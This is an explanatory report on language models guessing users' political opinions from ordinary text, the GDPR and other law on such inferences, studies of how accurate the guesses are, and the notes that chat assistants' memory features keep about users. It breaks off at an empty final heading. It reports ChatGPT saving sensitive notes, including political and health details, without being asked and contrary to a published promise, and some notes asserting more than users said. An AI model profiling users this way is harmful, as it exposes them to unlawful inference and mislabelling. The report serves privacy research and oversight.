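# Language models inferring users' political opinions and the limits set by data protection law

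## What it means for a language model to infer a political opinion

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models. People write about politics in the same forums and feeds where they write about their cars and children, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns which habits and phrases go with which political camp. It can apply those patterns to the person typing and make a political inference, which is a guess about someone's political opinion or party based on data in which that person did not state it. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, in principle prohibits organisations from processing data about political opinions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) point out in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*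 that lawmakers designed such protections for a world in which someone had to actively collect sensitive data.

In an invented chat, a user in the United States asks an assistant which pickup truck will tow a two-horse trailer. He then asks for help wording a flyer for his church's Wednesday supper. Last, he asks what to look for when visiting a small Christian school, because he is considering moving his daughter there from a public school. He mentions no party, candidate or law. A model might still conclude that he lives outside a big city, that he is a practising Protestant, and that he probably votes Republican. What he wrote supports the guess about religion fairly directly, but the guess about his vote rests entirely on how people who write such things tend to vote. That guess could easily be wrong, because a Baptist deacon in Georgia who has always voted Democratic might send the same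 three messages.

### How a truck comes to point to a party

The correlations a language model uses to infer political opinions already exist among people. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the choice between a pickup and an electric car, and between brewed tea and a latte, as examples of visible preferences that often go with private traits. The paper lists several possible causes, including that people befriend, settle near and copy others like themselves, and that geography shapes both tastes and votes. Some of the links are recent, such as those involving Tesla and Taylor Swift, whose names have become politically charged.

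A model learns these links during training, when developers give it an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the next word better. Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) explain in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for a Council of Europe committee, that the system first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts receive similar vectors, and further layers of the model then combine the vectors of a whole passage. If complaints about gun control follow talk of towing and church suppers more often than praise for gun control does, learning that pattern improves the model's predictions, so training reinforces it. No one writes a rule linking trucks to Republicans or has to tell the model how any author voted.

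Training of this kind does not test whether a connection is true of a particular person. Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe a German journalist who had covered criminal trials for years. A chatbot attributed the crimes to him because his name had appeared near them in so many articles.

Each cue in the invented chat is weak evidence, but together the cues are stronger. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the user is as likely to be a Republican as a Democrat before he types anything, and that Republicans are 1.5 times as likely as Democrats to ask the truck question, 1.5 times as likely to ask for the flyer, and 1.3 times as likely to ask about the school. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a probability near 75%. That is too high because the cues surely overlap: someone who runs church suppers is already more likely than average to consider a Christian school. A language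 model does not do this calculation as such, but the arithmetic shows why a long chat history reveals more than a single question.

### What the Facebook classifiers needed

Computers could guess people's politics from their tastes well before chatbots existed. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from more than 58,000 volunteers, who provided their Facebook Likes (pages and posts they had approved with a click), demographic profiles and psychological test results. A later article, *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, describes how the researchers built a table covering some 55,000 Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked an item. They used a standard technique called singular value decomposition to reduce the table to 100 components, each a blend of Likes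 that tend to occur together, and predicted traits from those components. Their model correctly distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. Kosinski believed the results would apply to a wider range of online behaviours, according to the University of Cambridge's account of the study.

The builders of such a model needed thousands of people whose politics they already knew, and they had to fit it to the trait they wanted to predict. The resulting classifier could use only Likes as input.

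A general language model can guess a person's traits from their posts without first being trained on people whose traits are known. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed this early in *Beyond Memorization*, using off-the-shelf models and adding a fixed set of instructions to each person's posts. In one example, GPT-4 placed a commuter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. The researchers tested eight traits on Reddit profiles, including age, income and place of birth but not politics, and put the cost at a hundredth of that of human readers. Lee and colleagues later tested party allegiance and found that models guess it well above chance, even from posts on subjects other than politics. Researchers still need people whose politics are known to measure how often a model is right.

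The change also matters for the law. A company had to decide to build a classifier that inferred party preference from Likes, and doing so left behind a dataset and software, whereas a company that runs a chat assistant may never have made any decision about its users' politics.

### From encoding to passing on

"The model inferred his politics" can describe at least five different events, which differ in who could notice them and what would stop them.

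The model may *encode* the trait. As it processes the message about the truck, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, and some pattern in those numbers may indicate whether the writer is likely to be conservative. The user cannot see this pattern, and the company can see it only by looking for it with special tools.

The assistant may use the inferred trait in an answer. If the user asks it a month later to explain a tax proposal, it might lead with the arguments that conservatives favour. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report a comparable effect with gender: in their tests, a user who mentioned ballet was more likely than one who mentioned wrestling to have nursing, rather than medicine, suggested as a good career. An individual user can hardly detect this because he never sees the answer someone else would have received.

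A language model may *state* its guess about a user's political opinion when asked, either by the user or by a stranger who has pasted in the user's posts. This is the easiest form of inference to observe and to suppress, but it is a poor guide to the other forms, because a model that declines to guess a user's party can still encode it and use it in an answer.

The assistant may store the guess. Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe memory features as functions that keep a user's interaction history and use it to personalise later responses, and in some cases to develop the product further. A stored note that reads "leans conservative" remains after the conversation ends and can affect every later one. Notes can also contain details that suggest a political opinion without stating it. If a note reads "Drives a pickup, organises church suppers", the model can make the guess again each time it reads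 it.

Finally, the company may *pass on* the guess, or a label based on it, to advertisers or anyone else. People the user has never dealt with then have this information, and deleting his chat history does not remove it from their records. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give the example of the social network X, whose advertising system let advertisers include or exclude users by labels tied to political views.

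Encoding comes first, but the other events need not follow in order. An assistant can store a guess that it never uses, or use one that it would refuse to state. Each event can also be more or less deliberate, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti arrange their cases on that scale. It runs from X's advertising labels, which somebody designed, to chatbots that pick up a trait as a by-product of processing text. One line of instructions can move a chatbot along the scale. They cite Grok, a chatbot offered on X, which had a "romance" persona with instructions to find out the user's sexual orientation.

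### What the GDPR forbids

Whether the GDPR applies depends on four definitions in Article 4. One of them, personal data, means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes a chat tied to a user's account and a guess attached to that account. Ruschemeier (2025) notes in *Generative AI and data protection* that a model processes personal data when it produces details about a real person, whether or not those details are right.

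Under the GDPR, processing means almost anything done with personal data. The definition expressly includes storage, use and disclosure, which match three of the five events above. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, for instance by predicting their preferences, interests or behaviour. A model's guess about how someone votes clearly fits this definition, though the GDPR does not forbid profiling as such.

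The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed, and is responsible for that processing. For a consumer assistant, the controller is usually the company offering the service. The model has no legal duties. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU, even if their servers are in California.

The ban is in Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*. Its first paragraph prohibits processing personal data "revealing" someone's political opinions. The same ban covers data that reveal a person's ethnicity, religion, philosophical convictions or union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. There is no separate rule for inferred opinions, so whether the ban covers them depends on the meaning of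 "revealing". The EU's highest court has read the word broadly enough to include what one can deduce from other data.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the ban covers every system on their scale, including silent encoding. They argue that this makes a vast family of AI systems unlawful, but that exempting encoding would let a company locate the political pattern inside its model, exploit it, and maintain that it had never profiled anyone. The second problem is less serious than it looks, because a company that locates and exploits the pattern has knowingly gone beyond encoding to use. The first is harder to answer, because a model cannot process a message about a church supper without computing something about the kind of person who writes it.

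Article 9 has ten exceptions. Most concern settings such as employment, medicine or the courts, and three could plausibly matter for an assistant.

One legal ground for inferring a user's political opinions is explicit consent to one or more specified purposes. Accepting general terms of service is unlikely to suffice. A provider would have to ask users explicitly whether it may infer their political opinions and for what purpose. It would have to ask before making the inference, which is difficult when the inference arises as a by-product.

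Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". It clearly covers a politician's party membership, but not a private chat. If a man publicly posts photographs of his truck, it would take a further argument to show that he has also made public the vote someone could infer from them.

The third ground is substantial public interest. The processing needs a basis in EU or national law, so a company cannot rely on its own view of what is good for the public. That law must be proportionate and contain safeguards. British law, for example, lets registered political parties process data on political opinions if they have a suitable policy document in place.

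A controller that relies on an exception in Article 9 also needs a legal basis under Article 6, which Ruschemeier stresses is required for all processing of personal data. Article 6 lists six legal bases. Companies often rely on legitimate interests, which applies when the company pursues a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the person concerned do not outweigh it. Another basis is performance of a contract. Neither is among the exceptions in Article 9, so a provider may have a valid basis for answering the question about the trailer but no permission to infer from it which party the user supports.

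### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and Article 9 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) still bans processing data that reveal political opinions. Since August 2025, it has expressly required any processing under an exception to have a basis in Article 6 as well. In *Special category data*, the ICO, the British regulator, advises that in most circumstances such data, "inferred or otherwise", should not be used to target people with political messages without their explicit consent.

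California's Civil Code, as reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), counts inferences that build a profile of someone's attitudes as personal information. In the state attorney general's *Opinion No. 20-303*, Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded that people may demand to see the inferences a business holds about them. But the list of sensitive information in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) includes religious beliefs and union membership and leaves out political opinions. A person could therefore ask a business to limit its use of their religion as sensitive data, but their inferred party would count as ordinary personal information.

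## Guessing party allegiance from forum posts

Staab and colleagues left politics out of their 2023 experiment, but its design shaped much of the later work. They read 520 random Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and recorded whichever of eight traits they could infer from each. The best of the nine models they tested matched their answers about 85% of the time on its first guess. That figure covers only traits that a careful person could infer from the posts, with a search engine for the hardest cases, and roughly three-quarters of the answers fell in the two easiest of five grades of difficulty.

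According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), most research since then has followed a similar plan, using clean, prepared material and a fixed list of traits to look for. A fair test of political inference needs people whose party the researchers know from a source other than the posts the model reads. In a March 2026 study, Lee and colleagues found such people in two places.

### Debaters and Reddit users

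On the website Debate.org, two users argued for and against a proposition. Members could state their party, and Lee and colleagues selected the 3,511 who had named the Republicans (1,776) or the Democrats (1,735). Together, these users had taken part in 18,602 debates. Whoever opened a debate filed it under one of 23 categories, such as Politics, Religion or Music, and the researchers counted everything outside Politics as "general". They combined everything a user had argued in one debate into a single text, which gave them 22,265 texts.

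Reddit users do not declare a party, so the researchers inferred it from where they commented. They collected the comments under popular posts in r/Conservative and r/democrats, two of the topic forums that Reddit calls subreddits. They dropped anyone whose comments there drew more downvotes than upvotes on average, assuming that partisans upvote their own side. From the rest they sampled 1,000 users per forum and fetched up to 100 of each user's recent comments from across Reddit, excluding the two partisan forums. After cleaning, they had 993 Republicans and 999 Democrats. A "text" in this half of the study means everything a user wrote in one subreddit. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the subreddits into the same 23 categories.

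Five of the researchers then checked the method by reading 50 comments from the two partisan forums and guessing which side each writer was on. Individually they were right 85% of the time, and their majority guess was right 92% of the time. The labels therefore seem to be a sound record of which side a person supports on Reddit, but nobody checked how these people vote.

The researchers gave every text to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta that people can run on their own machines. They told each model to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and to add a confidence score from 1 to 5. Neither model was trained on the labelled users, and neither was allowed to answer "can't tell". The prompt in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) lets a model label a forum user as left, right or unknown.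 A forced choice lowers the average score because it includes guesses about texts with no political content. It also doesn't show how often a model would have declined to guess if it could.

### Scores on a single text

Lee and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For Republicans, precision is the share of the people a model calls Republican who really are Republican. Recall is the share of the real Republicans whom the model calls Republican. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

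F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The researchers calculate this for each party and average the two results to get the "macro" F1 score. In a group with equal numbers of each party, a model that called everybody Republican would score 0.67 on Republicans but 0 on Democrats, so its macro F1 would be 0.33.

Suppose a model classifies 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. It labels 90 people Republican, 60 of them correctly, and 110 people Democratic, 70 of them correctly. Its F1 score is 0.63 for Republicans and 0.67 for Democrats, which average to a macro F1 score of 0.65. Its accuracy is also 65%, because it labels 130 of the 200 people correctly. When the two groups are about the same size, macro F1 is usually close to accuracy, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

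On single texts from all topics, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. GPT-4o was therefore wrong more than a third of the time, and Llama did only slightly better than chance on Reddit. If an assistant had only one message, its guess about the writer's party would usually be poor.

Performance varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o's guesses were about as good as chance where it reported the lowest confidence, and its score rose above 0.8 where it reported the highest. The confidence scores were therefore informative, and the researchers used them when they moved from classifying texts to classifying people.

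### Three ways of combining guesses

Most users had written several texts, and the model's guesses often differed between texts by the same user. Lee and colleagues tried three rules for combining these guesses into one per user.

Majority vote picks the party that the model named most often across a user's texts. The confidence-weighted average counts each Republican guess as 1 and each Democratic guess as 0, and weights each guess by its confidence. A result above one half means Republican. The maximum-confidence rule takes a majority vote among only the texts on which the model reported its highest confidence for that user.

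Suppose a user has written four texts, and the model labels one Republican with confidence 5 and the other three Democratic with confidence 1, 1 and 2. A majority vote classifies him as a Democrat. The weighted average is 5 ÷ (5 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 5/9, or about 0.56, which classifies him as a Republican. The maximum-confidence rule also classifies him as a Republican, because it uses only the text with the highest confidence. If the confidence on the last Democratic text were 4 instead of 2, the weighted average would fall to 5/11, or about 0.45, and classify him as a Democrat, while the maximum-confidence result would stay the same.

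The maximum-confidence rule did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, website and type of text. These are GPT-4o's scores, with that rule for the user-level rows:

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, all topics | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One text, general topics | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| One user, general topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One user, politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

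Accuracy starts lower on Reddit than on Debate.org but ends well above it, probably because the average Reddit user supplied about 21 general texts and the average debater about five, giving Reddit users far more chances to reveal their allegiance. Most of the texts hardly helped. The maximum-confidence rule relied on an average of only 2.4 per Reddit user, which was enough to identify the party correctly about four times in five. This matters for chat assistants, whose users can write hundreds of messages.

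### Against classifiers with training data

Lee and colleagues also tried the older method used in the Facebook study. They trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the texts, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this with different splits until every text had been used for testing. On single general texts from Debate.org, a plain logistic regression on word frequencies scored 0.612 and GPT-4o scored 0.619, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Reddit, the best trained classifier scored 0.579 and GPT-4o scored 0.606.

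At the level of users, the gap on Debate.org was wider. With majority voting on both sides, GPT-4o scored 0.632 on general topics and the same logistic regression 0.577. On Reddit the figures were 0.642 for GPT-4o and 0.619 for the best classifier. GPT-4o's larger lead on Reddit appears only once its confidence scores come in: it reached 0.693 with the weighted average and 0.689 with the maximum-confidence rule. (These user-level scores are lower than those in the table above, probably because each round of testing used only a fifth of the texts.)

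The researchers did not apply confidence weighting to the trained classifiers, on the grounds that such classifiers produce no confidence scores. This is a little unfair, since a logistic regression produces a probability for every text, which they could have used as a weight. It is unclear how much of GPT-4o's advantage would remain in a matched comparison. On this evidence, the new models' main advantage is convenience, since someone with a few thousand labelled partisans and some programming skill could already do nearly as well on a single post.

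### What gave people away

Religion was almost as revealing as politics. GPT-4o scored 0.742 using only users' Religion texts on Debate.org, compared with 0.750 for Politics, 0.698 for Science and 0.687 for Health. Sports, music, fashion and films were much less revealing. Categories that were easy to predict from on one website tended to be easy on the other, with a correlation of 0.67 for GPT-4o.

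Lee and colleagues found that the language in the revealing categories was closer to that of political debates, and that more of the participants also joined political debates. On Debate.org, each of these factors correlated with higher scores, at around 0.6. The two overlap because people who often argue about politics use the same vocabulary in other discussions.

To find the words that mattered, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence across all texts containing each word. "Penny" scored low in the Economics category, as did "foods" in Health and "car" in Cars. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" scored high, and so did "boomer" in Entertainment. Some of the revealing words came mostly from one side. For example, Democrats wrote far more often than Republicans about EVs and about Rivian, a maker of electric trucks and cars. But both sides used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally,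 and GPT-4o still made confident guesses from texts with those words. Word frequency cannot explain that confidence, so the model must have been using what the writers said about those subjects.

Some of the texts labelled "general" are close to political. A person who argues about abortion under the heading of Health, for example, comes close to stating a political opinion. In the Reddit half, GPT-4o also filed r/MarchAgainstNazis under Society, r/AskLibertarians under Philosophy, r/climateskeptics under Science and r/FOXNEWS under News, so all four counted as general.

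Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test to address this problem. They trained a filter on half of the users to recognise political texts, then used it to remove such texts from the general categories of the other half. GPT-4o's user-level score on general topics fell only slightly on Debate.org, from 0.685 to 0.670. On Reddit it fell from 0.799 to 0.722, so a fair part of the headline result probably came from political texts in the general categories. The filter was also weak on Reddit, with a macro F1 score of 0.673 at telling political from general texts, so it will have missed some political ones. The filtered scores are still well above chance. GPT-4o would perhaps guess correctly for seven in ten active Reddit users who avoid politics, and possibly fewer.

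The allegiance of the man with the horse trailer would be harder to guess than most of these. Debate.org's Religion texts are arguments, often about doctrine or morals, and a request to word a supper flyer contains much less of either. His towing question is on a topic where words like "car" barely helped GPT-4o guess allegiance.

### Quieter people and newer models

Everyone in the study had either declared a party on a debating site or won approval in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to reveal their political allegiance. GPT-4o did about equally well on Reddit users whose comments were very popular in those forums and on users whose comments were less popular, which is somewhat reassuring, but both groups were posting in partisan forums. The study includes none of the many Americans who identify with neither party, or who vote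 for one without ever discussing it.

Accuracy depends heavily on how explicit the writers are about their politics. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) had GPT-4 guess the party of politicians from single social media messages. It was right 93% of the time for American politicians, and Törnberg found that it beat both human coders and trained classifiers in every country he tested. But politicians post about politics as part of their job. When the text is an ordinary person's comments about films, accuracy falls most of the way from 93% to chance.

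Another concern is that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the Debate.org arguments, which are public and date from 2007 to 2018. OpenAI and Meta have not disclosed their training data in enough detail for the researchers to check.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected ordinary chats with an assistant for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Such chats are closer than forum posts to the situation this report covers. The researchers gave 38 American students a chatbot for two weeks and asked them to use it for their usual text-based queries. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on topics including coursework, recipes, car repairs and code. The researchers then asked two models from 2025 to read each history and write a paragraph with their best guess at the student's political views. The students judged the paragraph at least somewhat accurate in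 71% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

Unlike the models in the forum study, these models could decline to guess. They declined far more often for politics than for personality, usually because the chats contained no relevant evidence. The students' ratings are a more lenient test than matching a declared party. Many students would find a paragraph that credits them with moderate, somewhat liberal views somewhat accurate, and 27 of the 38 described themselves as moderate or liberal. Still, Jain and colleagues show that two weeks of everyday requests can be enough for a guess that the user recognises.

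The best evidence on the models of 2026 comes from Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. He ran scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, in which an invented user expressed a clear view on a single issue. He then asked the system to place that user on a scale from 0 to 10. On abortion and climate change, the scale ran from conservative to liberal, and all six systems put the users in the right order, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Current models can therefore readily infer a general political outlook from one stated opinion. This is much easier than inferring it from cues such as trucks and suppers, because the user has already stated a political opinion. The Catalan conversations were easier still, because the user talked about independence and the scale ran from unionist to pro-independence,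 so the system only had to report the view the user had expressed.

Newer models would probably beat GPT-4o on the forum posts too, but their accuracy has a limit. If Republicans and Democrats ask about a leaking water pump in the same words, no model can use that question to tell them apart.

### More than two parties

Most European voters choose among five or more parties, and the evidence on how well language models can guess party allegiance in such systems is patchy. Few researchers work on the problem. Inference of personal attributes made up only 5.8% of the published privacy research surveyed in *Position* (2025).

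*Regional and Temporal Patterns of Partisan Polarization during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports a high macro F1 score, 0.91, for sorting Twitter users among five Canadian parties. But it relied on purpose-built classifiers, and its method began with users whose profile descriptions contained party keywords, which made guessing their allegiance unnecessary.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested a general model on more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 volunteers in Australia, using nothing the volunteers had written. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, guessed the viewer's traits after each browsing session with a short note of its reasons, and then combined the notes into one profile. Lee and colleagues also combined weak guesses, but they added up scores, whereas here the model weighed the reasons. Chen and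 colleagues report that the model inferred party preference, age, education and other traits better than baselines built from census figures, and about as well as human judges or better. Such baselines are useful because, when parties differ in size, a guesser can do quite well just by naming the biggest.

A language model can estimate an election result accurately even when its guesses about individual voters are unreliable. In a Czech study, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models short profiles of 3,880 survey respondents, with details such as age, education, district, income and interest in politics. For each profile, the models estimated how likely the person was to vote for each of eight parties or alliances, or for some other party, in the 2021 election. Added together, the estimates came close to the official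 result. Neruda and colleagues do not claim the same accuracy for individuals, and they cite earlier work that found individual guesses noisy and biased. They also note that demographic facts poorly explain who votes for ANO, a centrist populist party. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a national total, but that does not make an assistant's guess about a single user more accurate.

Unequal party sizes cause trouble even for a good classifier. Lee and colleagues tested two groups of nearly equal size. Take instead a country where 10% of people support a certain party, and assume a model that correctly flags 80% of its supporters and correctly clears 80% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people there are 100 supporters, and the model flags 80 of them. There are also 900 people who support some other party or none, and the model wrongly flags 180 of those. Only 80 of the 260 people it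 has flagged support the party:

0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%

If the two parties were equal in size, the same model would correctly label 80% of the people it flagged. To do as well with the small party, it would have to cut its false alarms from 180 to 20, or about 2% of the non-supporters, while still finding 80 supporters. Raising the confidence required to flag someone would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more supporters. The 180 people with a false label also have a legal interest in it, because the European rules cover wrong guesses too.

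## What ChatGPT's memory records about its users

A wrong guess about someone's party does more harm if a memory feature keeps it after the chat ends. OpenAI announced such a feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, and Anthropic and Google have since added their own to Claude and Gemini. Researchers have studied what ChatGPT records about users and whether notes on their political views change its later answers.

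### From a message to a saved note

Chat assistants can use tools, small programs that the model starts by writing a command in a fixed format. ChatGPT has tools that make images and search files, and one named "bio" that writes, changes and deletes notes about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the traces "bio" leaves in people's chat records.

A user can ask ChatGPT to remember something, such as that she is vegetarian. According to OpenAI, the model can also save a note without being asked when a message contains something that might be useful in future conversations. The company does not disclose how the model decides what is useful. In an example from January 2026, a user wrote "I prefer work life balance", and ChatGPT saved "User prefers work-life balance".

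ChatGPT stores its notes about a user in the user's account, separately from the chats. According to OpenAI's launch post for the feature, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not erase the notes that came from it. To remove a fact, the user has to delete both the note and the chat, and OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days.

When the user opens a new chat, the software sends the model saved notes along with the question, but the user sees only the question. The notes don't change the model itself. OpenAI told users in January 2026 that ChatGPT always considers saved notes unless the user deletes them.

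### Past chats without notes

ChatGPT can also draw on past chats even if it saved no notes from them. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. A saved note is a fixed sentence that the user can read and delete, but what ChatGPT takes from past chats can change over time, and there is no separate limit on how much it can use.

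OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes two versions of memory. The "improved" version continually updates a broad summary of the user's context, while the older one keeps a list of separate notes. Users may be able to view a summary, but OpenAI warns that it can leave things out. A "Sources" display under an answer can list the past chats or notes behind it, though perhaps not all of them. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the original.

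Users can read a guess about their politics if ChatGPT has saved it as a note. If the model instead guesses afresh from old messages each time, the guess is harder to find because it won't be in any list of notes.

Claude has a similar division. It writes short notes by topic while the user chats, and paying users can also have it search their old conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that these searches retrieve relevant passages for the model to use and are shown in the chat. Gemini generates what Google calls "personalised insights" from stored chats. Some users can view and edit a summary of what it has gathered, but users have to delete a chat to stop Gemini from using it.

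### What the companies say about political views

When OpenAI launched memory, it said it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). OpenAI's help page still made much the same promise on 23 January 2026, when Dash and colleagues took a screenshot. By late October, OpenAI had removed it. The company now tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it, and points them to temporary chats to avoid this. It does not mention politics. The new wording does not prove that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT differently, as the company may only have dropped a promise it could not keep.

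Anthropic also became more specific over the same period about what Claude remembers. It extended Claude's memory to all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. At first Claude condensed a user's chats into a daily summary. In July it switched to notes by topic, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Studie*. A later update added an explicit rule, set out in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*: by default, Claude does not store topics related to health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar matters. Users can switch on "include sensitive topics in memory", and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. If they switch the setting off again, Claude deletes the sensitive notes already saved. It never saves some facts, including criminal history and immigration status, even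 on request.

This is the clearest of the three policies, but it has gaps. The rule covers notes. The search of past chats is a separate setting, on by default for users who have it, and Anthropic lists no exclusion there for conversations about politics. A rule about topics also does little against indirect cues, such as a note that the user needs a truck to tow a horse trailer. Cornelißen notes that nobody has independently checked how reliably Claude follows the rule.

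In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use material from services such as Gmail and Google Photos. Fortune (2026) reported that the feature is off by default. Google says Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss such data if the user asks. Avoiding assumptions is closer to refraining from inference than a rule about what can be saved in notes. But Google presents this as an aim, and its example is health rather than political opinions.

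The other feature uses past Gemini chats. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, shows that Google named it "Memory" in March 2026 and then described it only for users outside the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). By October, Google had removed that restriction from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and listed Memory among the features for which it relies on users' consent under EU and British law. In both versions, Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise its answers. It is unclear whether agreeing to a memory feature counts as the explicit consent that Article 9 requires for political opinions.

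### What 65 people's notes contained

Outsiders normally cannot see what an assistant has saved. But Article 15 of the GDPR lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, which also helps researchers audit such systems. Dash and colleagues used data that 80 ChatGPT users had requested and then donated. The users came from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies, and each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. About a third lived in the United States, and most of the others lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

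The bio tool produces a standard confirmation message when it updates memory. The researchers searched for these messages and traced each one back to what the user had just written. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. In conversations that produced at least one note, about one user message in eleven led to a note.

Users had asked for very few of these notes. Only 84, or 4%, followed a message containing a term such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without being asked. This test is coarse, because people can ask for a note in other words. The search terms the researchers list are also in English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. A larger analysis still suggests that the real figure is low. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 notes from 766 people,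 using OpenAI's GPT-5 to label them, and found signs of a request in just 0.6%.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label every note using the GDPR's definitions. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7%, or roughly 144 notes, as containing special category data, the kinds that Article 9 protects. About 35 people, or 54% of the participants with notes, had at least one note containing special category data. Such a small share of notes could affect so many people because each person had about 32 notes on average.

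Health information appeared in 61% of the sensitive notes. The other 56 or so contained only other kinds of special category data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. ChatGPT therefore probably saved few explicit statements of political opinion, perhaps a few dozen at most among 2,050 notes. Garimella's larger collection was also mostly ordinary, with about 65% of its notes containing nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit.

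The labels do not match the law exactly. Even a note such as "prefers short answers" is personal data once it is tied to an account, so the true share of notes that are personal data should be close to 100% rather than 28%. For special category data, the researchers told GPT-4o to quote the exact words in the note that contained the sensitive information. This method finds opinions that a note states but will tend to miss those that a reader could infer. For example, a note about church suppers might well count as religious but would probably not count as political.

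GPT-4o also made mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English notes by hand and agreed with each other on 88% of them, but with the model on only 74% on average. Such mistakes matter most for a rare category. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless notes, about 57 of the 144 flagged notes would be errors. The 7% is therefore a rough estimate, and any figure for political opinions alone would be rougher.

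The 65 people in the study are not representative of ChatGPT's users. Of the original 80, 58 were men, and people willing to donate their chats may have shared less sensitive material than those who refuse. The study is still good evidence that ChatGPT kept sensitive notes on ordinary users at a time when OpenAI said it had trained it not to do so unless asked. OpenAI has since revised the system, and it is unknown how often the current version does this.

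### How closely the notes follow what people wrote

A note records an inference only if it goes beyond what the user said. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of notes were directly grounded in the user's words. They measured this by word overlap, the share of a note's words that also occur in the user's messages and earlier notes. Common words match easily, and a longer history gives them more chances to match. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

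A second test is more informative. GPT-4o rated how well each note followed from the user's history, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating of the note | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

GPT-4o agreed with two human raters about 94% of the time on a sample of 50. Some of its ratings were too low because ChatGPT had taken facts from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Still, about one note in five went beyond what the user had written.

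When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." Most people who ask for similar bands do like the original, but this user might have been making a playlist for a friend. If ChatGPT inferred political opinions the same way, it would record that a student opposes gun control because she asked for arguments against it, perhaps for a school debate. That note would look just like one based on something she had said about herself.

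Errors of this kind may also spread. When the researchers added the user's notes from other conversations to the comparison, the overlap between notes and their sources rose from 70% to 84%, and they suggest that existing notes may influence what ChatGPT writes next. This is weak evidence, because a larger body of text would raise the overlap anyway.

### Rewording questions to prevent notes

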